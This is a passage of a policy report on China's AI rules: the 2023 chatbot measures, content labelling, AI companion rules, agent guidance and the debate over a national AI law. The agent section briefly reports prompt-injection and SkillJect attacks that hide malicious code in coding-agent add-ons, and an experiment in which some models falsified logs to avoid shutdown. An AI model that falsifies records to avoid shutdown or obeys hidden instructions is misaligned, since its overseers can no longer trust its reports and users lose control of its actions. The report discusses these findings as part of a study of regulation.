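| Fines | Only under other laws | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | Only under other laws |

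The April draft took its security assessment from the CAC's 2018 rules, its filing procedure from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, and its labels from the deepfake rules. It cited all three by name. Sheehan attributed the draft's speed to this reuse. The revision left the labels and the filing procedure almost unchanged.

The new demands fared worse. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could promise. Kimball Chen of DigiChina explained that these models learn patterns from text that contains both truth and error, and have no built-in way to tell them apart. Chen added that the draft did not define truth. The draft also did not specify whether an incomplete answer, which can mislead people as badly as a false one, would count as a breach.

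The final measures relaxed this duty by requiring providers only to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. What counts as effective depends on the type of service. A company can now comply even if its chatbot is sometimes wrong, although an official looking for fault can still argue that it should have tried harder. The clause on training data changed in the same way. Toner had warned that the original version would make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble enough data to keep up with foreign competitors, though it might also have pushed them to build better filters.

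The exemption for research is harder to assess, because readers disagreed about what the draft had meant. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to services for the public. The Chinese sentence can equally be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. Toner noticed that every later article addressed providers of products and services, which seemed to exclude pure research. The final text added a sentence exempting companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the words "to the public" an important addition to the final text, but the draft already contained them.

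Even so, that sentence greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices, according to Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, in *平衡与发展*. But the deepfake rules apply whether a service's customers are individuals, businesses or the public, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*. On that reading, a company that sells an online chatbot only to other businesses can be exempt from the 2023 measures and still have to obey the 2022 deepfake rules.

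Because of the same overlap, the July revision loosened the rules less than it seemed to. The final measures dropped the draft's clause on real names, but chatbot providers must still check identities under the deepfake rules. Other changes made more difference. The final measures removed a three-month deadline for stopping a model from repeating forbidden content, which would have been especially hard on open-source developers, according to The China Project. A weaker ban on collecting unnecessary personal information replaced the ban on profiling users from what they typed. The draft required companies to guard against addiction among all users, but the final version mentions only minors.

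One strict requirement in the draft remained in the final measures. The draft made anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface responsible for the content it produces, even if another company built the app. Toner found this appealingly simple but doubted that it was practical, since a model's developer can't control how a customer designs an app. The final measures moved the mention of interfaces into the definition of a provider.

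The final text also has two new articles on promoting the industry, which call for shared computing power and more public training data. The political demands hardly changed, and all content still has to uphold the "Core Socialist Values".

### A chatbot under each text

Suppose a company has trained a text chatbot on web pages and wants to offer it to the public as a phone app. The chatbot tells a user that a bridge opened in 1957, when it opened in 1968.

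Under the deepfake rules alone, the company would have had little to do while training the model beyond securing the data and handling personal information lawfully. At launch it would need to verify its users, label the chatbot's text if people could mistake it for a person's, and review prompts and answers. It would also need to carry out a security assessment and file with the registry, since a public chatbot can plausibly sway opinion. The rules require providers to correct the record when they find that someone has used their service to produce or spread false information. This makes sense when a user fakes a video of a bridge collapsing, but it fits the chatbot's mistake about the bridge poorly, because the user only asked a question and the software made the error.

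The April draft would have required the company to do much more of the work before launch. It would have had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and ensure that its web pages were true, objective and free of material that infringed copyright. It could not have ensured this for millions of pages. The wrong date alone would have been a breach, because the output was not "true and accurate". The company would have had three months from discovering the error to stop the model from repeating it, by retraining or similar means. If it refused to correct the problem, officials could have suspended the service and fined the company up to 100,000 yuan.

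Under the final measures, the company can build and test the chatbot privately without triggering the new duties. Once it opens the app to the public, it must use lawful sources for its training data and work on the data's quality. The wrong date is no longer a breach if the company has taken effective steps to improve accuracy. If the chatbot produced something illegal, such as a call for separatism, the company would have to stop and remove it, correct the model and report the incident.

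The final measures leave this company in a much better position on paper than the draft did, but they are less generous in practice. The company may be free to get a date wrong, but it still has to satisfy the officials who test large models before launch, as Pi and colleagues found.

### Why the CAC softened the draft

Experience with the deepfake rules explains very little of the July revision. Three months was little time to learn from enforcing them. The clauses that the CAC softened were new in April and never took effect, so no company could have failed to meet them.

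The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues, in a history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, that the first two sets of rules taught CAC officials what information was useful and which demands were technically feasible. The April draft fits this argument poorly, because its central demand was not feasible. One possible reason is that different people wrote the draft, which would mean the agency reused its paperwork more easily than its officials' experience. Sheehan infers from the offices named to receive comments that the CAC's legal bureau drafted the first two sets of rules and its cybersecurity coordination bureau drafted the third.

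Outside critics probably had more influence on the text. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, and the final measures reflected many of these proposals, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Technology companies, above all Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft came out.

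The evidence for the scholars' influence is stronger than the evidence for lobbying because the scholars' proposals were public and readers could compare them with the final text. For the lobbying, the Carnegie Endowment cites only a newspaper report on Ernie Bot's launch, published before the draft existed. The claim is still believable, as Baidu had a lot at stake and lobbyists seldom publish their requests. It would also be hard to separate pressure from information, because a company that told the CAC that no language model could guarantee truthful output would have been giving accurate information while protecting its own interests.

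Economic priorities changed at about the same time. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. New American export controls threatened China's supply of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. According to the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the government wanted to catch up and use AI to raise productivity.

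The final measures contain signs of this shift. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, came second on the list, and in China the order of signatures is one measure of a ministry's influence. The science ministry also signed. Neither had signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. The official explanation of the measures also begins with an instruction from Xi Jinping to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks.

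It is less clear when the text changed. The order published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) records that a CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May, only 13 days after the public comment period closed, and that the other six bodies agreed to them. It does not show whether the CAC had already softened the text by that meeting. If it had, the public comments probably mattered most, but if the changes came later, the economic ministries deserve more of the credit.

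Some softening would probably have happened in any year. Chinese regulators often change a draft after consultation, according to Asia Times, as they did with the recommendation rules in 2021. The 2023 revision went further than earlier ones but is still weak evidence of a lasting change in policy, according to the same article.

Most likely, the weak economy made officials willing to listen, and critics told them which clauses to change. The revisions fit this explanation. The new articles on computing power and public data look like the work of ministries that promote industry, and specialists had singled out the accuracy duty, the three-month deadline and the research clause as unworkable or unclear. The change to the accuracy duty counts as learning under Hall's definition, which covers learning from new information as well as from experience. It fails the stricter test because nobody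 can trace it to a problem that arose under an earlier rule.

Policy kept loosening for some time after July 2023, which suggests the revision was more than a single concession to Baidu. According to The Diplomat (2024), the final version of a technical standard for generative AI, released in February 2024, dropped some of the strictest security requirements in an earlier draft. By late March the CAC had approved 117 generative AI models for public use. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

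The Carnegie Endowment sees this as part of a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is right, some of the apparent learning in the July text could be undone once Chinese companies catch up. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored official confidence, and that March regulators adopted stricter labelling rules. In 2023, technological insecurity and a weak economy had both favoured looser control. The economy was still weak in 2025, so the two pressures now conflicted.

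## China's rules on labels, AI companions and agents

Chinese regulators have developed the labeling requirement further than any other part of the 2022 deepfake rules. In 2025 they specified what a label must contain, and in 2026 they began punishing companies that omit labels. They also issued rules for AI companions in 2026, which keep the filings and assessments from earlier rules but regulate how a product interacts with its users as well as the content it produces. They have issued mostly guidance for AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself.

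### Visible and hidden labels

The 2022 rules required labels but did not specify what they had to contain. The labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025 provide for a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. The Cyberspace Administration of China explained when it published a penalty in September 2026 that the hidden label must state that the material is synthetic and give the provider's name or code and a number for the item. If users can export what they make, the exported file needs a visible label too.

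A mandatory national standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day. It has a chapter on each kind of label and appendices of examples, including some for chat windows. Regulators issued it on 28 February 2025, giving companies six months to prepare, compared with thirty days for the deepfake rules. Chinese rules had required labels since 2019 without specifying their form, and the standard now does so, though the link to companies' experience is again an inference from the texts.

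*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, describes an everyday case. In August 2025 Wang Hao, who owns a bed and breakfast in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video celebrating a "new Maybach". He actually drives a van worth less than a tenth of the car's price, but people congratulated him and old friends called to ask for loans. Under the rules in force a month later, the video would have needed a label.

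### Punishing missing labels

The CAC announced its first batch of labelling cases on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It ordered platforms including Weibo, Douyin and WeChat to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). By early May the total had passed 98,000 accounts, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

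In April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) turned to the companies that make the tools and found that three ByteDance products failed to label AI content effectively, according to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. They were the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut, the content generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with invented characters. The penalties were mild. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, orders to fix the problem, warnings, and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. In July the CAC punished another batch of accounts and platforms for improperly labelled short videos.

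A smaller company fared worse. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China published the case of an unnamed company in Sichuan that offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. The company had added neither kind of label and had not carried out a proper security assessment. Officials ordered the mini-program offline, citing the 2018 assessment rules, the 2022 deepfake rules and the 2025 labelling measures. The older rules still apply because the newer ones add detail without replacing them.

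In another case in the same notice, a Jiangsu company received a warning for skipping the security assessment. Its two websites passed users' questions to several other companies' models. The legal newsletter HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, concludes that such a business cannot assume the model's developer carries all the duties, but doubts that every product built on someone else's model needs an assessment. Guangzhou's guide lets services that call a filed model register without submitting an assessment report. The CAC did not say whether the Jiangsu company had registered, so other companies can't tell from this case exactly when an assessment is required.

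Labels are much easier to check than most of the CAC's other requirements. An official can generate a picture, look at it and open its metadata without knowing anything about the model. Finding unlabelled material that is already circulating is harder, because a screenshot doesn't keep the original metadata. Platforms then have to guess from the content, and sometimes guess wrong.

One such mistake reached the Beijing Internet Court after a platform's algorithm classified original writing by a user surnamed Tang as unlabelled AI content, hid it and silenced the account. The platform argued that its detection method was a technical secret. According to Fei (2026), in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*, the court found it unrealistic to demand drafts of a piece written on the spot. It also found that the platform had to give a reasonable explanation, because it controlled all the evidence about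 its algorithm. The court made the platform restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The court accepted 6,909 disputes over platforms' penalties in the first ten months of 2026, up from 311 in all of 2024. Most probably had nothing to do with AI labels, since the category also covers online shopping and live streaming.

The CAC's totals are poor evidence of how well labelling works. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September. But the campaign also covered false information, vulgar content and impersonation, and nobody has published the share of AI material that carries a label.

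### Rules for AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a lasting character, such as a friend, a lover or a dead relative. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* traces problems with these apps to April 2023, when the developer MiniMax withdrew its app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they created. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai branch summoned the operator of another app, Zhumengdao, over content that harmed minors.

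The CAC published draft rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. That was more than three years after Glow's withdrawal, whereas the chatbot rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the delay came before the draft. Ready-made tools help an agency write a rule quickly, but don't make it decide to act sooner. The CAC also had less reason to hurry because it could already punish pornographic chats under existing content rules. Those rules did much less about dependence. For example, the 2023 chatbot measures required providers to prevent addiction only among minors.

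The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked people to send comments on the draft to its bureau of network management technology. Sheehan inferred from the addresses for comments on the earlier AI rules that two other CAC bureaus had written them. By the same reasoning, a third bureau wrote this draft.

Much of the procedure still follows earlier rules. According to a Japanese translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's order, the final text requires providers to register their algorithms under the 2021 rules and adds a yearly check of their filings. It keeps the labeling requirements and, much as the deepfake rules did, requires app stores to check that a companion app's assessment and filing are complete. The 2021 rules already included a special mode for minors and services for older people, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

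The security assessment in the companion rules closely follows the CAC's 2018 rules, which required one when a service launched, when new technology changed it substantially, or when its user numbers grew markedly. The companion rules repeat these triggers in the same order but set the growth threshold at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They also require every companion service to do an assessment at launch, whether or not it has "public opinion properties". The CAC had used that concept to decide which services needed an assessment, but dropped it here because it fits private conversations with an AI companion poorly.

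The main addition is a set of duties on emotional dependence, which protect users of all ages. Providers may not flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. If a user seems addicted, the provider must prominently remind them that an AI is producing the replies. Providers must also let users leave easily and stop when asked, without prolonging the conversation. These duties concern the product's behaviour over weeks or months, so a reviewer who reads a single message could miss a violation.

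### From the draft to the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | Only those with continuous emotional interaction; customer service, study and work tools without it are exempt |
| Users who mention suicide | A human takes over the chat and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and alerts the contact |
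| Emergency contacts | Minors and older users must name a guardian or contact | All users must do so |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other companion services under 14 |
| Older users | No characters that imitate their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Long sessions | Reminder to pause after two hours | Reminder of time spent every two hours |
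| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information in chats |
| Major safety risks | Restrict the user concerned and report to the authorities | Restrict the service and keep records |
| Fines where other laws are silent | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the breach harms someone's life or health |

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, judges in its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that the CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The clearest example is the human takeover requirement, which would have required every companion app to have trained staff available day and night. A small company could hardly have afforded them. The final version is less strict about what the company must do in the conversation, but the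 requirement to name an emergency contact now covers everyone, including adults who may not want their family to know they use such an app.

Child protection became stricter overall. The final rules ban virtual partners and relatives outright for anyone under 18, and a new clause forbids content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop bad habits. The special mode for minors must also suit different age groups. However, the final rules require a guardian's consent only for those under 14, whereas the draft required it for all minors, so a 15-year-old can use a companion that plays a friend without asking a parent.

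The revision partly resembles the 2023 revision of the chatbot rules. The CAC again wrote a demanding draft by itself and softened it before it took effect, and the economic planning commission again signed the final text. But this time the CAC added fines, which it had removed from the chatbot rules. The fines are still small for a company the size of ByteDance.

### An app with 100,000 monthly users

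Suppose a small company runs an app that lets people talk to characters they design. Before launch, it assessed the app's security and filed its algorithm, and the app store checked both. A year later, the app has 300,000 registered users, and its monthly users pass 100,000. The rules set a threshold for each number, and reaching either one is enough to require another assessment, so the company must do one and send the report to the CAC's provincial office. The rules set no deadline for this.

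The second report should be more informative than the first, because much of the information it requires does not exist when an app launches. The company has to report how many people use the app, for how long and at what ages, and how it recognises and handles users in crisis. It must also describe its training data, its protection of minors and older people, its response to complaints, and whether it has fixed any serious problems. The provincial office reviews these reports on paper every year and verifies them, and it can inspect the company in person. If the company skips the assessment and ignores an order to do it, officials can shut the service and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000.

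The company's other duties depend on who is chatting. It must refuse a 16-year-old who asks for a virtual girlfriend, and it needs a parent's consent before a 13-year-old can chat even with an imaginary explorer. An adult who chats all evening gets a reminder every two hours. When the adult says goodbye, the character must end the chat and can't press them to stay. If the adult writes about wanting to die, the company must offer help and alert their emergency contact.

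Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) observes that the assessment has no heading for emotional dependence, the rules' main concern, and covers it only indirectly, for instance through data on how long people use the service. A company could therefore report accurately under every heading without measuring whether its users are dependent.

### What companies did in July

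The rules allow adults to have virtual partners, but the largest platforms withdrew the feature. Tencent removed companions from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July Alibaba closed the custom characters on Qwen, and ByteDance discontinued those on Doubao, giving users until 15 October to move their data. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users that March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security. Some users had spent years training a character to speak like a dead relative or partner and mourned its loss on social media, while some parents were relieved.

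The vague scope probably encouraged companies to remove the characters. A general assistant is exempt as long as it avoids "continuous emotional interaction", but it is unclear exactly when a study helper becomes a companion. Removing the characters is an easy way to keep the rest of the product outside the rules. Officials can count this as compliance, but the loss falls mostly on users, who don't appear in any filing.

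ByteDance directed its Doubao users to Maoxiang, one of the three apps that regulators had punished over labels in April. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July states only that the app "may" verify ages, and the app mostly relies on users or guardians to turn on the mode for minors. That mode has only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. Other chatbots gained users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks, according to Sixth Tone, but a minor can still register with an adult's identity or phone number.

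Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the rules' central definition imprecise and want a general formula combined with a list of examples. They would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, whose positions the rules leave unclear. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people by a single standard, and propose considering users' mental condition. That would fit the concern about dependence much better, since a lonely 40-year-old may be at greater risk than a sociable 70-year-old, but companies would have to collect very sensitive information.

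According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companion apps must still follow the three earlier sets of AI rules. In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital humans, which are lifelike virtual figures such as AI presenters. The draft reuses the requirements for labels, filing and security assessment. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, explain that the companion rules govern how an algorithm interacts with people, while the draft concerns whose identity the algorithm takes on. Under the draft, a company would need a person's separate consent to build a figure from their face or other sensitive data, and would have to delete the figure if the person withdrew consent.

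### Guidance for agents

An agent can send messages, move files or make purchases, so it can do damage without producing text that a censor would object to. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described a Chinese standards roadmap that showed growing concern about losing control of AI and about the abuse of open-source models. In early 2026 the agent OpenClaw attracted wide attention, and Chinese cybersecurity authorities responded with a series of separate warnings.

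TC260, the committee that writes China's standards for cybersecurity and AI safety, then took a more systematic approach in a 90-page report published that spring. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats and measures against them. According to Concordia AI, which belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, the report focuses on near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

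The committee proposed eight new standards and prioritised six for the next one to two years. They include a basic security framework, which will probably come first, and standards for testing agents, connecting them securely, managing groups of them and classifying their uses by risk. On 1 July, TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. The guidelines differ from the registry, which collects information mainly from providers. This change makes sense because an agent's danger depends heavily on what its user lets it access.

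In September 2026 the government released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and recommends measures against them. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compares the three versions in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The first, from 2024, dealt with the risks of AI and its applications. The second added indirect effects, such as those on employment, and the third pays closer attention to agents and to AI in physical machines. Wen notes that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. China appears to have no binding rule specifically for agents so far.

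### Using content tools to control actions

In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao argues that the earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data protection, and that agents pose problems well beyond content moderation. Examples include stolen passwords and hidden instructions that make an agent do something its user never authorised.

Some research shows that a record of what an agent wrote may be a poor guide to what it did. Concordia AI describes an attack called SkillJect, in which researchers hid malicious code in add-ons for coding agents and kept the accompanying instructions innocent. It succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for openly malicious instructions. A filter that looks for forbidden text would find little. In another experiment, researchers gave ten leading models dilemmas in which they could complete a task only by doing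 something harmful, and eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, so these figures don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

The CAC's recent enforcement has focused mainly on content. In its national campaign against AI misuse, it punished platforms that hosted "agents" for sexual material in the agents' cover images, profiles and dialogue, Xinhua reports. Those products sound more like companion characters than software that acts for its user.

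Some of the older tools could be adapted to agents better than others. Visible labels would do little, since a fraudulent payment harms its victim whether or not anyone knows that an AI made it. Hidden labels look more useful. They attach a provider's code to each item, and doing the same for an agent's actions could help investigators trace an action to the company behind it. The registry could record which tools and permissions an agent has, but users change these constantly, so the record would often be out of date.

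Testing before launch is the most promising of them, but it would need different equipment for agents. Officials can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but to test an agent they need a simulation of the systems it will work in, such as a mailbox or a bank account, and have to check what changed there. The companion rules already encourage companies to use a government-backed sandbox, a closed environment for testing, which could serve this purpose. Those rules also require a service to stop when the user says so, and agents need a similar requirement.

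### Ethics review by another ministry

The closest thing to a binding rule on autonomous systems comes from outside the CAC. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies published measures on ethics review for AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review projects before they begin, and can hire outside service centres to do the work. The committees consider human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

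According to Duan and colleagues, three kinds of project also need a review by outside experts. The first is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that threaten safety or health, which would include some agents but probably not one that books flights. The second involves systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The third involves algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The CAC used to apply that last phrase when deciding which AI companions need a security assessment. It no longer does, but another ministry's measures still contain the phrase.

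To limit duplication, the measures let a project skip the expert review if it already goes through a registration, filing or approval that makes ethics a condition. This could cover a companion app that has filed with the CAC. How strict the reviews are will depend largely on standards that don't exist yet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank that led the 2019 committee on recommendation algorithms, plans to help write them and may open its own review centre.

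## China's debate over a single AI law

A Chinese company that makes AI companions has to follow several sets of rules from the CAC, and some of its projects may also need an ethics review under measures from the industry ministry. No national AI law ties these rules together. The government announced in 2023 that it was preparing one, dropped it from its plans two years later, and now promises to speed it up.

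### From the 2023 plan to November 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a yearly plan of the laws it intends to work on. Its 2023 and 2024 plans included a draft AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, which passes most Chinese laws. The 2025 plan dropped the draft law and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one law, several laws or a few amendments.

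Delegates to the National People's Congress kept proposing an AI law. According to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, the committees that handle such proposals gave no meaningful update on the proposed law in their 2025 reports.

Official statements became more definite during 2026. In March the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation. One of its members, Xu Anbiao, told 环球时报 (2026), a party newspaper, that such legislation was a problem for the whole world, not only China. The justice minister, He Rong, also promised faster research that month, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation itself. The technology news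 site TMTPost reported that on 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI law".

The planning agency made its fullest statement on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said the government would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang compared this legislation to the beams and pillars of a house, and promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. The news site Phoenix reported that officials would also regularly check how the rules were working and revise outdated clauses, and that companies would get transition periods and sandboxes for particular industries.

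Phoenix connects the timing to a series of incidents in which American companies' AI models broke into other organisations' systems. Chinese security officials were worried by the autumn, and in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But the State Council had promised comprehensive legislation in May, so the incidents may have added urgency to an effort already under way.

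The law is still not on the legislature's schedule. The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, and AI is in neither group. It appears in a third group, for preparatory projects, alongside online violence, taxation and support for farming. The bodies responsible are to proceed with research and drafting, and the committee will review the results "as circumstances allow".

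The government has apparently not published its own draft. The Standing Committee normally discusses a bill at three sessions before voting, and the sessions are usually about two months apart, so even a bill submitted this month would be unlikely to pass before spring 2027.

### What an agency rule can do

The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes China's laws, which rank just below the constitution. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws, and the rules of ministries and agencies rank below those regulations. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions all have this lowest national rank.

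An agency must base its rules on a higher law, and the CAC relies mainly on three. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 covers network security and the duties of network operators, the Data Security Law of 2021 covers data handling in general, and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers data about individuals. The personal information law forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. The CAC's 2021 rules applied that principle to recommendation algorithms and left the punishment to other laws. This helps the agency because the personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's yearly revenue.

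Under China's Legislation Law, an agency may not add to people's duties or reduce their rights without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. Only a law can establish the basic institutions of civil law, which include property and liability.

The State Council also limits the fines an agency can create. In November 2021 it raised the ceiling to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation harms people's life, health or financial security. The maximum fine in the CAC's August draft of its recommendation rules matched the previous ceiling, and the change probably explains why the final version that December set a higher one. The companion rules use both new ceilings. These fines are trivial for ByteDance, but they are poor evidence that the CAC wanted to be lenient, because it could hardly have set higher ones.

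A rule's legal rank also matters in court. Some Chinese publishers now print a warning in their books that nobody may use the text to train AI. The 2023 chatbot measures require companies to respect intellectual property in training, but China's copyright law has no clause on AI training. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that a judge can use the measures to reason about industry standards and how careful a company should have been, but can't base a finding of copyright infringement directly on them. A publisher that sues an AI company for infringement therefore has to rely on the copyright law.

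### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee has already added some AI provisions to a national statute, the Cybersecurity Law. It passed the amendments in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting basic research and the development of algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. The state must also improve ethical norms, monitor and assess risks, and strengthen security oversight. The article's second paragraph supports the use of AI to protect networks.

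All of these commitments belong to the state. The article creates no new duties for companies, no new rights for users, and no penalty of its own. The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, but that fine applies to breaches of the law's general network security duties.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more enthusiastic. Zhi told Legal Daily (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026) that the amendment gives reliable and controllable AI a solid legal basis. This is true for the agencies, which can now cite a national law when they write rules on AI risks, but the amendment does not help the publisher in court.

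### The case for "small-incision" laws

Chinese officials use the surgical term "small incision" for a law that deals with one specific problem in a few provisions, often alongside the slogan "small, fast, flexible". At a press conference on 27 May 2026, the deputy justice minister Wu Zeng said both methods had helped the government respond quickly, and gave examples as narrow as rules on supplying international cruise ships in port. State television reported that Wu also promised faster research on comprehensive AI legislation at the same event, so the ministry evidently does not think it has to choose one approach permanently.

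Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a single AI law for now, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They called conditions for a unified national law "not ripe" and a systematic AI law "not advisable", saying such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

The history of the Cybersecurity Law supports this worry. The law took effect in June 2017, and its first amendment took effect eight and a half years later. In September 2022, the CAC proposed amending it, so the revision took more than three years. During that time, the CAC issued its final rules on deepfakes, chatbots and labels. If legislators had put the deepfake rules into a law in 2022, they might still have been discussing how to add chatbots after ByteDance's chatbot had gained a mass audience.

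Zhi agrees that narrow rules should come first. The uses of AI vary widely between industries, and Zhi argues that rules for each field can be more precise. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) translates the point as "avoiding the excessive generality that often accompanies comprehensive legislation". Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes can inform a later national law.

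Some cities and provinces have begun to provide such experience. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local laws to promote their AI industries in 2022. In October 2026, *AI立法地方探路*, an article in the state magazine Outlook, described local AI legislation as a useful way to explore options for later safety rules. A local law is less risky to try than a national one, but it is a limited test of how to regulate a chatbot that people use all over the country.

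Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that regulators had built a complete set of reusable tools by overseeing social media, online games and e-commerce, and could adapt them as AI changed. The algorithm registry is good evidence that regulators can adapt their tools. Dai's claim that the set is complete is harder to defend, since Chinese regulators still have mostly guidance for overseeing AI agents.

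Yao Xu of Fudan University in Shanghai writes in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that a new technology may need ten years before its wider effects become visible, and that legislators who act after that usually meet little resistance. Because AI moves too fast for legislators to wait that long, Yao concludes that "enacting a comprehensive, all-encompassing law is by no means the best path" and recommends "moving fast in small steps".

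Yao's main warning concerns the EU's data protection law, which many countries copied, often taking three or four years to do so. By the time their versions took effect, Yao argues, Europeans had begun to see problems in the original, and the copies were hard to change. Yao also considers the EU's AI Act a cautionary example, though Chinese regulators could still try its method of sorting systems by risk.

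Small steps would have to include changes to old tools as well as new rules. Companies had filed nearly 800 generative AI models by the time of Yao's interview in May 2026, and Yao thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing process needs reform. The CAC has mostly added procedures to the registry and seldom removed any. A regulator that works in small steps and only adds procedures will eventually create something as burdensome as a comprehensive law, without anyone having designed it.

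It is also hard to know when conditions would be "ripe". Zhi wants legislators first to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. This is sensible, but Zhi does not say how much understanding would be enough, and because the technology improves every month, legislators could always find a reason to wait. The Collingridge dilemma, which several experts raised with Procuratorate Daily, applies to this waiting too. Narrow rules make waiting less dangerous, but only for harms that an agency has already decided to regulate.

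### The case for a single law

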